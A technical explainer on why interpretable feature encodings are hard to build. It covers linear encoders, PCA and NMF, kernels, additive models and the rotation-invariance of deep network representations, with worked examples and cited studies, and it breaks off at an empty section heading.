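# Accuracy and interpretability in learned representations: why interpretable encodings are hard to build

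## Encodings, features and what an explanation needs from them

Before a machine learning model makes a prediction, it turns its input, such as a photograph, a paragraph or a row of patient records, into a list of numbers called an encoding. Deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic, learn their encodings from examples. These encodings support accurate predictions, but the individual numbers usually don't stand for anything a person could name. In an interpretable encoding, each number stands for something its intended user understands, such as a patient's age or whether the bird in a picture has a red wing. This lets people check a prediction against what they know and challenge it when it looks wrong. Researchers have found it hard to build interpretable encodings without losing the accuracy of a deep network.

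### Encoder and label predictor

It helps to cut a model in two. Write $x$ for the input, $z$ for the encoding and $y$ for the prediction, for example the species of the bird. Then

$$z = g(x), \qquad y = f(z).$$

The function $g$ is the encoder and $f$ is the label predictor. A feature is one measurable property in $z$, usually a single coordinate $z_i$ but sometimes a direction across several coordinates. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) further divides the encoder $g$ into two maps. The first, called the backbone, turns the input into a hidden representation, and the second turns that representation into properties people can name. A final map turns those properties into the prediction. Barbiero notes that this final map is linear in most such designs, so nearly all the difficulty is in the encoder.

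The label predictor is linear when it computes its score as a weighted sum, $s = b + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_k z_k$. A classifier then turns the score into a probability or a category by a fixed rule. An encoder is linear when each of its features is a weighted sum of its inputs. Any other predictor or encoder is non-linear. A deep network computes weighted sums in layers, with a non-linear function between them. Without those functions, each output would be just a weighted sum of the network's inputs.

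Accuracy is the share of new cases the model gets right. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, use the risk $R(h) = P[h(x) \neq y]$, which is the probability that a model $h$ mislabels a case drawn at random from the same source as its training examples. Accuracy is $1 - R(h)$.

A model is interpretable by design when its builders settle what the features mean before or during training. The alternative is to train for accuracy alone and look for an explanation afterwards. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that this second approach doesn't reduce predictive performance, but that an explanation made to satisfy people can be plausible and misleading. The two approaches can use exactly the same arithmetic, as in Barbiero's example of two encoders that both multiply the hidden representation by a matrix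 and apply an activation function. The first is part of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then the label from those, and its training objective includes human annotations. The second is a sparse encoder, where someone works out after training what each output seems to mean.

### Reading a prediction

Suppose a linear model scores reports of possible child abuse. Every report starts at 5.00, and a higher score means higher risk. The numbers here are invented.

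| Feature | Value $z_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Contribution $w_i z_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier referrals | 3 | 0.77 | +2.31 |
| Age of child in years | 4 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Past court involvements | 1 | 1.10 | +1.10 |

The score is 5.00 + 2.31 − 0.80 + 1.10 = 7.61, and the last column is the explanation. A social worker who reads that three earlier referrals added 2.3 can check them against the file. If two of the three are the same phone call entered twice, the correct count is 2 and the score should drop by 0.77.

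If a deep network supplies the encoding instead, the three names become "coordinate 17", "coordinate 41" and "coordinate 58", while every number in the table can stay the same. "Coordinate 17 added 2.3" is exactly true of the model, but a reader cannot check the coordinate's value against a file or dispute it.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why people can interpret a linear model. Its features are anchored in observations, each weight gives its feature a positive or negative contribution of a definite size, and the contributions add up. Coordinate 17 also makes a contribution with a definite sign and size that is added to the others, but it is not anchored in observations. Pixels are, but people do not understand images one pixel at a time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore put an encoder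 before the weighted sum. They want its outputs to preserve the relevant information, to represent each input using only a few outputs with little overlap, and to each have an immediate meaning for a human.

Even when a feature has a good name, its contribution needs a point of comparison. In *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, Rousseeuw (2024) doubts that people can easily see from an ordinary regression formula why one case came out unusually high or low, and proposes plotting the terms. Contributions are usually measured against the average case. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among its features by a rule from game theory. In its simplest form, it gives a linear model's feature the contribution $w_i(z_i - \bar z_i)$, where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average. If the average referred child has four earlier referrals, then a child's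 three earlier referrals contribute −0.77 and now count as reassuring.

More detail would not make coordinate 17 understandable, because the reader lacks a vocabulary for it. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Explaining Explanations* that anyone can give a perfectly accurate account of a neural network by printing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a standard image classifier, that means printing about 50 million parameters and, for a single picture, about 10 billion operations.

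### What a feature must offer its user

Most papers that use the phrase "interpretable feature" don't define it. For *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) searched 19 leading conferences and journals for machine-learning papers from 2015 onwards that used the phrase or an equivalent, and found 106. Only 30 define the term or offer a way to measure it, even briefly. Seven of the 30 count a feature as interpretable if humans chose or built it, or would have. Four define interpretable features by contrast with those that neural networks and similar methods produce. Only one of the 106 papers measured the interpretability of features directly with a user study.

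*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) proposes a definition of interpretability that depends on the user. It compares two ways of reaching an answer for the same input. In the first, the model computes its answer and someone translates that answer into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the features into the user's terms and the user works out the answer unaided. The model is interpretable to that user to the extent that the two answers agree. Nobody could check this for every raw input, since even a picture of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels can take $2^{100}$ forms, about $10^{30}$. If the model instead predicts from ten yes-or-no features of the picture, there are 1,024 combinations to check. Checking only these combinations is sound only when each feature's translation is correct and the features retain the picture's information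 about the label.

Zytek and colleagues drew their taxonomy from five applied projects (child welfare, online courses, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring). It lists properties that particular users turned out to need. Their running example is a model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Only words and codes the user knows | Horsepower | x12 |
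| Human-worded | The user's own natural phrasing | Color | "Color is blue" (true or false) |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity the user can reason about | Horsepower | Normalized horsepower |
| Meaningful | A reason to believe it bears on the outcome | Horsepower | Color |
| Abstract concept | An expert's combination of simpler features | Quality | Horsepower |
| Trackable | A clear link back to the raw data | Yearly miles travelled | Quality |
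| Simulatable | Enough detail for the user to recompute it | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled |
| Predictive | Correlation with the outcome | x12 | Color |
| Model-ready | The final format the model trains on | Normalized horsepower | Horsepower |

The spreadsheet feature x12 is an arbitrary engineered quantity that happens to predict speed. Like coordinate 17, it is ready for a model to use but has none of the properties that would help a driver or a mechanic.

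Different people need different kinds of features. Zytek and colleagues distinguish developers, theorists, ethicists, decision makers and the people whom decisions affect. Developers and theorists mostly want features in the form the model uses. Decision makers want features that refer to the world they work in, but the level of detail they need varies. Surgeons wanted the original pulse signal next to its average, while teachers of online courses got more from a summary such as "participation" than from hours of video watched.

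The child-welfare project is the best documented of the five, and it shows the risk of stopping at the first row. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year with 19 social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The county was introducing a LASSO regression, a linear model whose training pushes many weights to zero. It uses 461 features to score, from 1 to 20, how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. The researchers built several displays to accompany the score, and 13 of the social workers tried them in 73 case analyses. A list of feature contributions was the right format for them, since they marked it as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, compared with 20.5% for the next best display.

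The features caused the trouble, even though they were selected by people and described in plain English. Screeners struggled with statements such as "child has siblings: False". The model encoded age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no age bands, so a band could contribute a lot while the number contributed nothing. One screener noticed that two missing parental birth dates lowered a child's risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective", the screener remarked.

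The first two complaints were easy to fix. The researchers rewrote the false statements as true ones ("child does not have siblings") and merged the age features by adding up their contributions. The feature for missing birth dates is readable and even understandable, but no rewording will make it meaningful to someone who sees no reason for its link to the outcome. Yet that link may well exist in the county's data. Removing the feature would please the screeners but lose whatever predictive value it has.

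The 91.8% should be treated with caution because participants reported helpfulness themselves, the feature values were synthetic, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. A more recent experiment at least isolates the effect of the features. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about telephone customers who switch provider and one about medical signs of smoking. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most predictive features and another on the five best-understood features among the eight or nine most predictive. In the medical data, this replaced two blood measurements, Gtp and serum creatinine, with age and weight.

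When participants compared the resulting explanations in pairs, they preferred the ones with understandable features about 64% of the time for the telephone data and 72% for the medical data. When other participants rated explanations one by one on a scale from 10 to 50, the differences were only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither was statistically significant. People can apparently tell which of two explanations they follow better, but Rossberg and colleagues did not test whether they understood either one correctly.

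All of this concerns tabular data, the only kind that Zytek and colleagues' taxonomy covers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) extracts features from vision models and tests whether people can predict where in a new image a feature will respond and whether they can describe what it represents. The two tests rank models in much the same order, but the scores do not correlate with the models' performance on any benchmark in the study, so a model's accuracy does not indicate how readable its features are.

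### Transparent algorithms and decomposable features

Lipton argues that the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are opaque conflates several ideas. One is algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but this generally can't be proved for a deep network. Another is simulatability, which means that a person could work through every calculation in the whole model in reasonable time. (Zytek and colleagues use "simulatable" for a single feature.) A third is decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

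The Colorado model does well on the first count but badly on simulatability, since nobody works through 461 terms in the five to ten minutes a team has for a case. After complaints, the researchers cut the default display to ten terms. Decomposability depends on the features, so a linear model over quantities like x12 lacks it, however simple the sum. Lipton also observes that deep networks usually start from raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to match their performance. In terms of $f$ and $g$, this engineering moves the unreadable part of the encoder from the model into data preparation, where it is easy to overlook.

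*Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, a set of MIT course notes, uses California house prices as an example. One model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, but its features come from principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with weighted sums of them. A reader can follow every step of the tree but learns nothing about houses. The encoder is linear, so a linear encoding isn't necessarily readable. The notes also compare two models that each account for about 85% of the variation in prices. One uses automatically engineered features and the other uses the original columns, and only the second gives a list of important features that a person can reason about.

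Even when features have good names, the meaning of a feature's weight depends on the other features in the encoding. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

### The trade-off as a constraint on encoders

Dziugaite and colleagues avoid the quarrel over definitions. They assume that someone has already judged which models count as interpretable, and study what happens when training may choose only among those. The same idea applies to encoders. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be all the encoders a designer could use, $\mathcal{G}_I$ the subset whose features the intended user can read, and $\mathcal{F}$ the available label predictors. Because $\mathcal{G}_I$ lies inside $\mathcal{G}$,

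$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G},\, f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f \circ g) \;\le\; \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}_I,\, f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f \circ g).$$

The best readable encoder can never be more accurate than the best encoder overall. The gap between them is the accuracy lost by requiring readability, and it may be zero. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off exists only when no interpretable model belongs to the set of accurate ones.

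The inequality compares the best possible models, which training on a finite number of examples rarely finds. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's risk into approximation error, the risk of the best model in the allowed set, and estimation error, the extra risk from ending up with a worse one. Suppose the best unrestricted model errs on 5% of cases, but training produces one that errs on 11%, an estimation error of 6 points. The best model in a smaller, interpretable set might err on 8%, but the set might be so much easier to search that training produces a model that errs on 9%. The interpretable model is then more accurate, although the inequality still holds. An experiment that compares two trained models measures only their total risk, not how much comes from each type of error.

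How much accuracy is lost also depends on which properties the user requires. Turning normalized horsepower back into horsepower loses no information, so it should not affect accuracy. Requiring meaningful features can reduce accuracy considerably because, as Zytek and colleagues warn, it stops a model from using patterns that nobody expected. Requiring a short list of features is a further restriction. In the medical data of Rossberg and colleagues, the two five-feature models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on smokers and non-smokers) of 75.5% and 75.4%, so the preference for understandable features had almost no effect on accuracy. But an untuned model with all 24 features averaged 83.1%. The limit of five, which the researchers set to keep explanations short, probably accounts for most of that difference. For the telephone data, five features did as well as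 all 19.

In these cases a readable encoder was readily available, because a table already has named columns and $g$ can copy some of them. Zytek told Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, that the loss in performance was almost negligible when the child-welfare team retrained its model on interpretable features only. A photograph, however, consists of pixel brightnesses, and no selection of pixels amounts to "has a red wing", so an encoder with that feature has to compute it.

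## What linear functions of the input cannot express

The simplest encoder is a linear one. With $d$ inputs and $k$ features, it computes

$$z = Wx, \qquad z_i = W_{i1}x_1 + \dots + W_{id}x_d,$$

where $W$ is a table of $k \times d$ fixed weights. Each weight has a plain reading: raising input $x_j$ by one unit changes feature $z_i$ by $W_{ij}$, in every case and whatever the other inputs happen to be. If a linear model of house prices adds 2,000 dollars for one more square meter, it adds 2,000 dollars to a studio and to a mansion.

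This constancy also limits what the encoding can express. Putting a linear label predictor after it doesn't help, because

$$s = b + v^\top z = b + (v^\top W)\,x,$$

which is just another weighted sum of the raw inputs.

### Two switches and a lamp

Suppose two switches at the ends of a staircase control one lamp, which is on when the switches are in the same position. Write +1 for up and −1 for down, and +1 for a lit lamp and −1 for a dark one. The label is then the product of the inputs, $y = x_1 x_2$. A linear rule with a threshold predicts "on" whenever $b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero. Here is one such rule, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$:

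| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Lamp | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 (wrong) |

A linear function can get three of the four cases right, but no choice of weights gets all four. The score halfway between two points is the average of the scores at those points. The point (0, 0), where the score is $b$, is halfway between the two "on" cases, so if both score above zero, $b$ must be above zero too. But (0, 0) is also halfway between the two "off" cases, which must both score zero or less, so $b$ can't be above zero.

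Neither switch predicts the lamp's state by itself, since the lamp is on in half the cases with the first switch up and in half the cases with it down. An analyst who screened the inputs one at a time for correlation with the label would discard both. Adding one feature, $z = x_1x_2$, solves the task with a weight of 1, and the feature has a clear name, "the switches are in the same position". This encoding is both accurate and readable, but building it requires knowing which product to add.

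On real tabular data, linear models sometimes perform almost as well as nonlinear ones and sometimes far worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression, a linear classifier, with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on seven datasets. It reports macro F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, counts every category equally and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. On one dataset, logistic regression scores 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On two others, logistic regression scores 0.476 and 0.358, while XGBoost scores 0.942 and 0.974. A single decision tree scores 0.844 and 0.932 on those two, so most of the gap comes from linearity rather than from the lack of hundreds of trees.

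### Objects in pixels

A linear feature of a photograph multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight for that pixel's position and adds up the results. This could work as a bird detector if every bird appeared in the same spot, light and pose.

Suppose brightness runs from −1 for black to +1 for white, with medium gray at 0. Depending on the lighting, a dark bird against a bright sky and a pale bird against dark trees can be roughly each other's negatives, $x$ and $-x$. If a linear feature gives the first image a score of $b + s$, it gives the second $b - s$, where $b$ is its score for a blank gray image. A score above zero means that the feature detects a bird, and both scores can be above zero only if $b$ is. A linear feature that detects both birds therefore also detects one in a blank gray image.

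Changes in position are a worse problem. Suppose the score has to stay the same when the picture shifts in any direction, with pixels that leave at one edge reappearing at the opposite one. Then a single white pixel on a gray background must score the same wherever it is, so all the weights must be equal, and the feature measures only average brightness. Using a separate grid of weights for each position doesn't solve this. Detecting a bird at any position means checking whether at least one grid matches, which is not a weighted sum, and adding the grids together just makes another grid. Changes in pose cause similar trouble, because the pixels that show a wing in one picture show sky in another.

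A weighted sum of pixel brightnesses cannot express whether an outline runs between two neighboring pixels, because that depends on whether they differ, not on how bright either one is. A weighted sum of a trained deep network's activations can often identify a bird, but only after earlier layers have computed non-linear features like this one.

### Linear features without names

People may not be able to interpret a linear encoding even when it loses little accuracy. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Each linear feature computed from a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 weights, and its meaning depends on all of them together.

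Principal component analysis (PCA), the method behind the unreadable house-price features, is the standard way to choose $W$ without labels. After subtracting each input's average, PCA finds the first component, which is the weighted sum that varies most across the data when the squares of the weights add up to one. Each later component varies as much as possible while keeping its weights at right angles to those of every earlier component, so the products of matching weights add up to zero. No linear encoding with $k$ features allows a more accurate linear reconstruction of the data than the first $k$ components, measured by squared error.

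PCA gives nearly every input some weight, because any input that rises and falls with the others can add to a component's variation and nothing in the procedure favors a weight of zero. The weights have mixed signs because the components must be at right angles to each other. If all the inputs tend to rise together, the first component's weights all have the same sign, so every later component needs both positive and negative weights for the products with the first component's weights to sum to zero. With two inputs, the components are still easy to interpret. PCA on standardized floor area and number of rooms gives "area plus rooms", which is size, and "area minus rooms", which is high for homes with large rooms. With 50 inputs, the seventh component adds some inputs and subtracts others, using nearly all 50, which makes it hard to interpret.

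Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) forbids subtraction. It approximates each input as

$$x \approx h_1p_1 + \dots + h_kp_k, \qquad h_i \ge 0,\; p_i \ge 0,$$

where the $p_i$ are parts shared by the whole dataset and the amounts $h_i$ are the encoding. Here are both methods on invented counts of four words in three newspaper articles:

| Article | goal | match | vote | law | PCA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
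| Football report | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 2 and 0 |
| Election report | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 and 2 |
| Debate on stadium funding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

PCA needs only one component, with weights ½, ½, −½ and −½, to reconstruct the table exactly once the averages are added back. NMF is also exact but needs two parts, "goal, match" and "vote, law". The PCA encoding is shorter, but a reader has to work out that a negative value means politics and that zero means some of each, whereas the NMF parts are easy to name. On photographs of faces in a fixed position, NMF can produce parts that look like eyes or mouths, while PCA produces ghostly whole faces that make sense only when several are added and subtracted.

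NMF doesn't guarantee parts that people can name, though. The user has to choose the number of parts, different starting points can lead to different parts, and the data can't contain negative numbers. Only the reconstruction is linear, because finding how much of each part a new input contains means solving a small fitting problem. If a mouth moves to another corner of the picture, NMF still needs a new part to represent it.

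### Hand-made features and kernels

The most readable way to go beyond linear features is to write the missing ones by hand, as with the lamp. Doctors do this when they divide weight by height squared to get the body mass index. Such a feature can have a good name and keeps the final sum simple, but somebody has to think of it, and there are many candidates. The child-welfare model's 461 features have 106,030 possible pairwise products, and the pixels of a 100-by-100 grayscale picture have about 50 million. Readability can also suffer, as it does with the heavily engineered features Lipton warns about.

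Kernel methods add the products automatically. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how similar two cases are, and the model scores a new case by its similarity to the training cases:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_n \alpha_n\, k(x, x^{(n)}).$$

For many kernels, predicting from weighted similarities to training cases is equivalent to using a linear model on a large set of non-linear features that nobody writes out. Take $k(x, x') = (x_1x'_1 + x_2x'_2)^2$. For the two switches, multiplying out the square gives $2 + 2(x_1x_2)(x'_1x'_2)$, which is 4 if the lamp is in the same state in both cases and 0 if it isn't. The kernel includes the necessary product, $x_1x_2$, even though nobody specified it as a feature. But the explanation is a list of weighted training cases, and the reader has to guess what the similar ones have in common.

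These methods are also expensive. Gerber and Lloyd (2026), in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression*, note that without approximations their cost grows with the square or cube of the number of training cases. Their own model keeps a limited number of reference points, or centers, and computes one feature for each:

$$z_k = \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_j \frac{(x_j - c_{kj})^2}{\sigma_{kj}^2}\Big).$$

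The feature is 1 when the input coincides with center $c_k$ and falls toward 0 as the input moves away. The width $\sigma_{kj}$ sets how quickly it falls along each input variable $j$. With ten input variables and enough data, the default is 40 centers, which means 400 widths. Gerber and Lloyd point out that centers and widths have a geometric meaning, but that meaning is nearness in ten dimensions at once, which few people can picture.

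### One curve per input

Additive models keep every input separate and let its effect bend:

$$s = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

In a generalized additive model, each $f_j$ is typically a smooth curve. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) explains that this curve can be a weighted sum of fixed basis functions of $x_j$, so the model is still linear in these non-linear features. A neural additive model replaces each curve with a small neural network that takes only $x_j$ as input. Both models can express a risk that is high for the very young and the very old, which a single weight on age cannot do. No single number then sums up an input's effect, but a reader can plot $f_j$ and read off the contribution of any value.

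The lamp remains out of reach. An input that takes only two values has a "curve" through only two points, which is a straight line, so the additive model is no better than the linear one. Something similar happens with continuous inputs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests this with 1,000 artificial cases in which

$$y = x_1^2 + \log|x_2| \,\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big).$$

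The sine is positive as often as negative, so the effect of $x_2$ cancels on average and its fitted curve is nearly flat. The model accounts for 53% of the variation in $y$, compared with 97% for a model that can also use pairs of inputs. The flat curve is easy to read, but it would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that $x_2$ hardly matters.

The same researchers compared XGBoost on 24 real datasets with two additive models, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many shallow decision trees, and a neural additive model (NAM). They also ran EBM with added terms for pairs of inputs. They kept each model's settings fixed across datasets. The first two rows below give the root mean squared error, where lower is better, and the others give accuracy.

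| Dataset | EBM | NAM | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals per hour | 100.2 | 102.0 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Airfoil noise | 4.54 | 4.80 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| Phoneme (type of speech sound) | 0.827 | 0.808 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| Churn (customers who leave) | 0.887 | 0.885 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Adult (income above 50,000 dollars) | 0.870 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.870 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.683 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.664 |

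XGBoost beat the plain EBM by a noticeable margin on 12 of the 14 regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 classification datasets. The plain EBM can lose accuracy when the effect of one input depends on another. In the bike data, for example, rentals peak at the morning and evening commute on working days, but have one broad peak around midday on days off. An additive model has only one curve for the hour, so it averages the two patterns and gets both wrong. Adding terms for pairs of inputs closes about three quarters of the gap to XGBoost. Where such interactions matter little, as in the Adult data, an additive model loses no accuracy without them. Doohan and colleagues found no consistent winner between additive models and mostly shallow neural networks across 430 datasets.

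### Adding pairs

Including pairs of inputs seems to improve accuracy in general. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found that single-input curves alone did worse than models with pairs on every dataset they tried. With pairs, their additive model ranked 11th of 29 models on regression and 7th of 32 on classification, on a benchmark of 300 datasets. Triples required too much computation to run fully and brought no significant improvement in early experiments.

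But a pair's effect is harder to read than a curve because it is a surface, usually drawn as a heatmap. It belongs to two inputs jointly, so a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per input. In the bike model with pairs, moving from 8 to 10 in the morning on a working day lowers the predicted rentals by about 257 to 430, depending on the other inputs. According to *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the surfaces can also be so jagged that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a simple bell shape and reports accuracy on six datasets comparable to that of standard additive models and approaching that of unrestricted pairs.

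Another remedy is to draw several curves for one input, each for a stated condition, such as working days or days off. On the bike data, this reduces the error to 62.4. When 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour, they got 54% right using such curves and 34% right using a main curve with heatmaps. Practice may explain part of the difference, because everyone saw both displays and the researchers did not balance the order. Still, 34% is a poor result for a supposedly transparent model, and the 13 participants with advanced or expert knowledge of machine learning did no better with the heatmaps (31%).

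All these models start from columns that already have names. On a photograph, an additive model has one curve per pixel. If its score must stay the same when the picture shifts, every pixel needs the same curve, apart from a constant. But then shuffling the pixels wouldn't change the score either. Information about shape lies entirely in how pixels relate to each other, and adding pairwise terms to the model means choosing among 50 million surfaces, one for each pair of pixels. Deep networks avoid this choice by learning which combinations of pixels to compute.

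## Why the coordinates of a deep representation have no fixed meaning

The encoder of a deep network outputs a latent representation, a list of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. An accurate bird classifier may well have to compute whether the wing is red, but accuracy is no reason for that property to have its own coordinate.

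### Rotating a representation

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers for each picture of a bird, where $z_1$ measures how red the wing is and $z_2$ how long the beak is, both relative to the average bird. The label predictor scores one species as $s = 3z_1 + z_2$. Now rotate the representation by 45 degrees, which gives the new coordinates

$$r_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2},$$

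and change the label predictor's weights from 3 and 1 to $\sqrt2$ and $2\sqrt2$.

| Bird | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Score from $z$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Score from $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing, average beak | 2 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Average wing, long beak | 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| Red wing, long beak | 2 | 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

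The scores agree for every possible bird, because $\sqrt2\,r_1 + 2\sqrt2\,r_2 = (z_1 - z_2) + 2(z_1 + z_2) = 3z_1 + z_2$. But $r_1$ now measures redness minus beak length. A bird with a very red wing and a very long beak gets the same $r_1$ as a bird that is average in both.

The network can compute $r$ as easily as $z$. If the encoder's last step multiplies a hidden representation $h$ by a table of weights, $z = Wh$, then $r = (QW)h$, where $Q$ is the rotation and $QW$ is another table of the same size. Training for accuracy compares networks by their errors on the examples, and these two networks make the same errors, so it does not favor the readable one.

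Penalties on large weights don't reliably help either. The most common penalty adds up the squares of the weights, which gives $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ before the rotation and $2 + 8 = 10$ after it. $W$ and $QW$ also have equal sums of squares. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the label predictor's weights does favor the readable version here, because its total is 4 and the rotated version's is 4.24. But if the species' score were $z_1 + z_2$, the same penalty would favor the rotated version, which needs only a weight of 1.41 on $r_2$, while the readable version needs two weights of 1.

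The argument isn't limited to rotations. For any invertible map $T$, linear or not,

$$f \circ g = (f \circ T^{-1}) \circ (T \circ g),$$

so the encoder $T \circ g$ has the same risk as $g$ when the label predictor begins by undoing $T$. The only condition is that the network is flexible enough to include both changes.

Many language models meet this condition exactly for rotations. These models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. If the network normalizes this vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by its root-mean-square size, one can rotate the residual stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the network's output (*ARO*, 2026). The same rotation must apply throughout, from the input embeddings to the final output matrix.

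### Rotating a trained network

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) measured how rotating a representation affects its readability. The paper examined the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which had been trained on 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. The layer has 256 units. Each unit is one coordinate of the representation, and the layer computes it at every location in the picture.

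To test whether a unit matches a concept, they used images labeled with nearly 1,200 concepts, from colors and textures to lamps. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of locations where it responds most strongly, then divided the area the marked region shares with a concept by the total area that either covers. If the result was above 0.04, the unit counted as a detector for the concept. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

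After a random rotation of the 256 coordinates, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation can't reduce accuracy, since the rest of the network can undo it. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), confirmed that a network can also learn from the rotated version. The follow-up froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original representation and 51.7% with a rotated one.

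An overlap of 0.04 is a low threshold, since a "lamp detector" can meet it while responding mostly to things other than lamps. But Bau and colleagues report that their qualitative results don't depend on the threshold. They also asked people to judge descriptions of the 256 units. Raters agreed with human-written descriptions from an earlier study for 194 units, and they accepted the automatic label for 71% of those 194.

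The result shows that accuracy doesn't require readable coordinates. But if the axes of a trained network were arbitrary, another random rotation would make no difference to their readability on average. Something in the training other than accuracy must have favored the original axes.

### What makes some axes special

One likely cause is the activation function, which most networks apply to each coordinate separately. AlexNet uses the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first gives (2.12, 0.71), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back then gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). Because rotating back after the ReLU doesn't generally cancel a rotation before it, the architecture singles out certain axes, which researchers call a privileged basis.

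This also explains how an equally accurate rotated version can exist without ordinary training producing it. In the retraining test, the rotation came after the ReLU, where the next layer's weights can compensate for it. An ordinary AlexNet has no extra matrix there, so its encoder can't produce an arbitrary rotation of its output.

But a special axis doesn't have to be readable. A network can spread one concept over several neurons or use one neuron for several concepts, as it does when it stores more features than it has neurons (superposition). A ReLU isn't enough to make the axes readable. Bau and colleagues kept AlexNet's ReLU but added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's responses to a standard average and spread during training. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, while the number of concepts with a detector fell considerably. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier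 for the network to rotate its axes during training, but did not test this explanation.

Widening the layer seems to help. When the same researchers tripled it to 768 units and simplified the layers above it, many more concepts had detectors, and accuracy was only 0.5 points lower than for the standard network. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added detectors for few new concepts.

The training algorithm can single out axes too, even where the architecture doesn't. Plain gradient descent gives the same result in any rotated coordinate system. Adam, a widely used alternative, adjusts each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so its result depends on the axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment in which a rotation changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size, while gradient descent's result stayed the same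 up to rounding error.

Rotating the parameters affects Adam's performance more in some networks than in others. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that GPT-2, a small language model, trains significantly worse with Adam when its parameters are rotated. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) finds that Adam performs about as well after a rotation for the image classifier ResNet-50.

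None of these experiments measured whether the favored axes mean anything to people. In the matrix experiment, no axes are best for Adam on average, because the random starting weights have no preferred direction. Adam's results can therefore depend on the axes even when the axes have no meaning.

### Independent features are not unique

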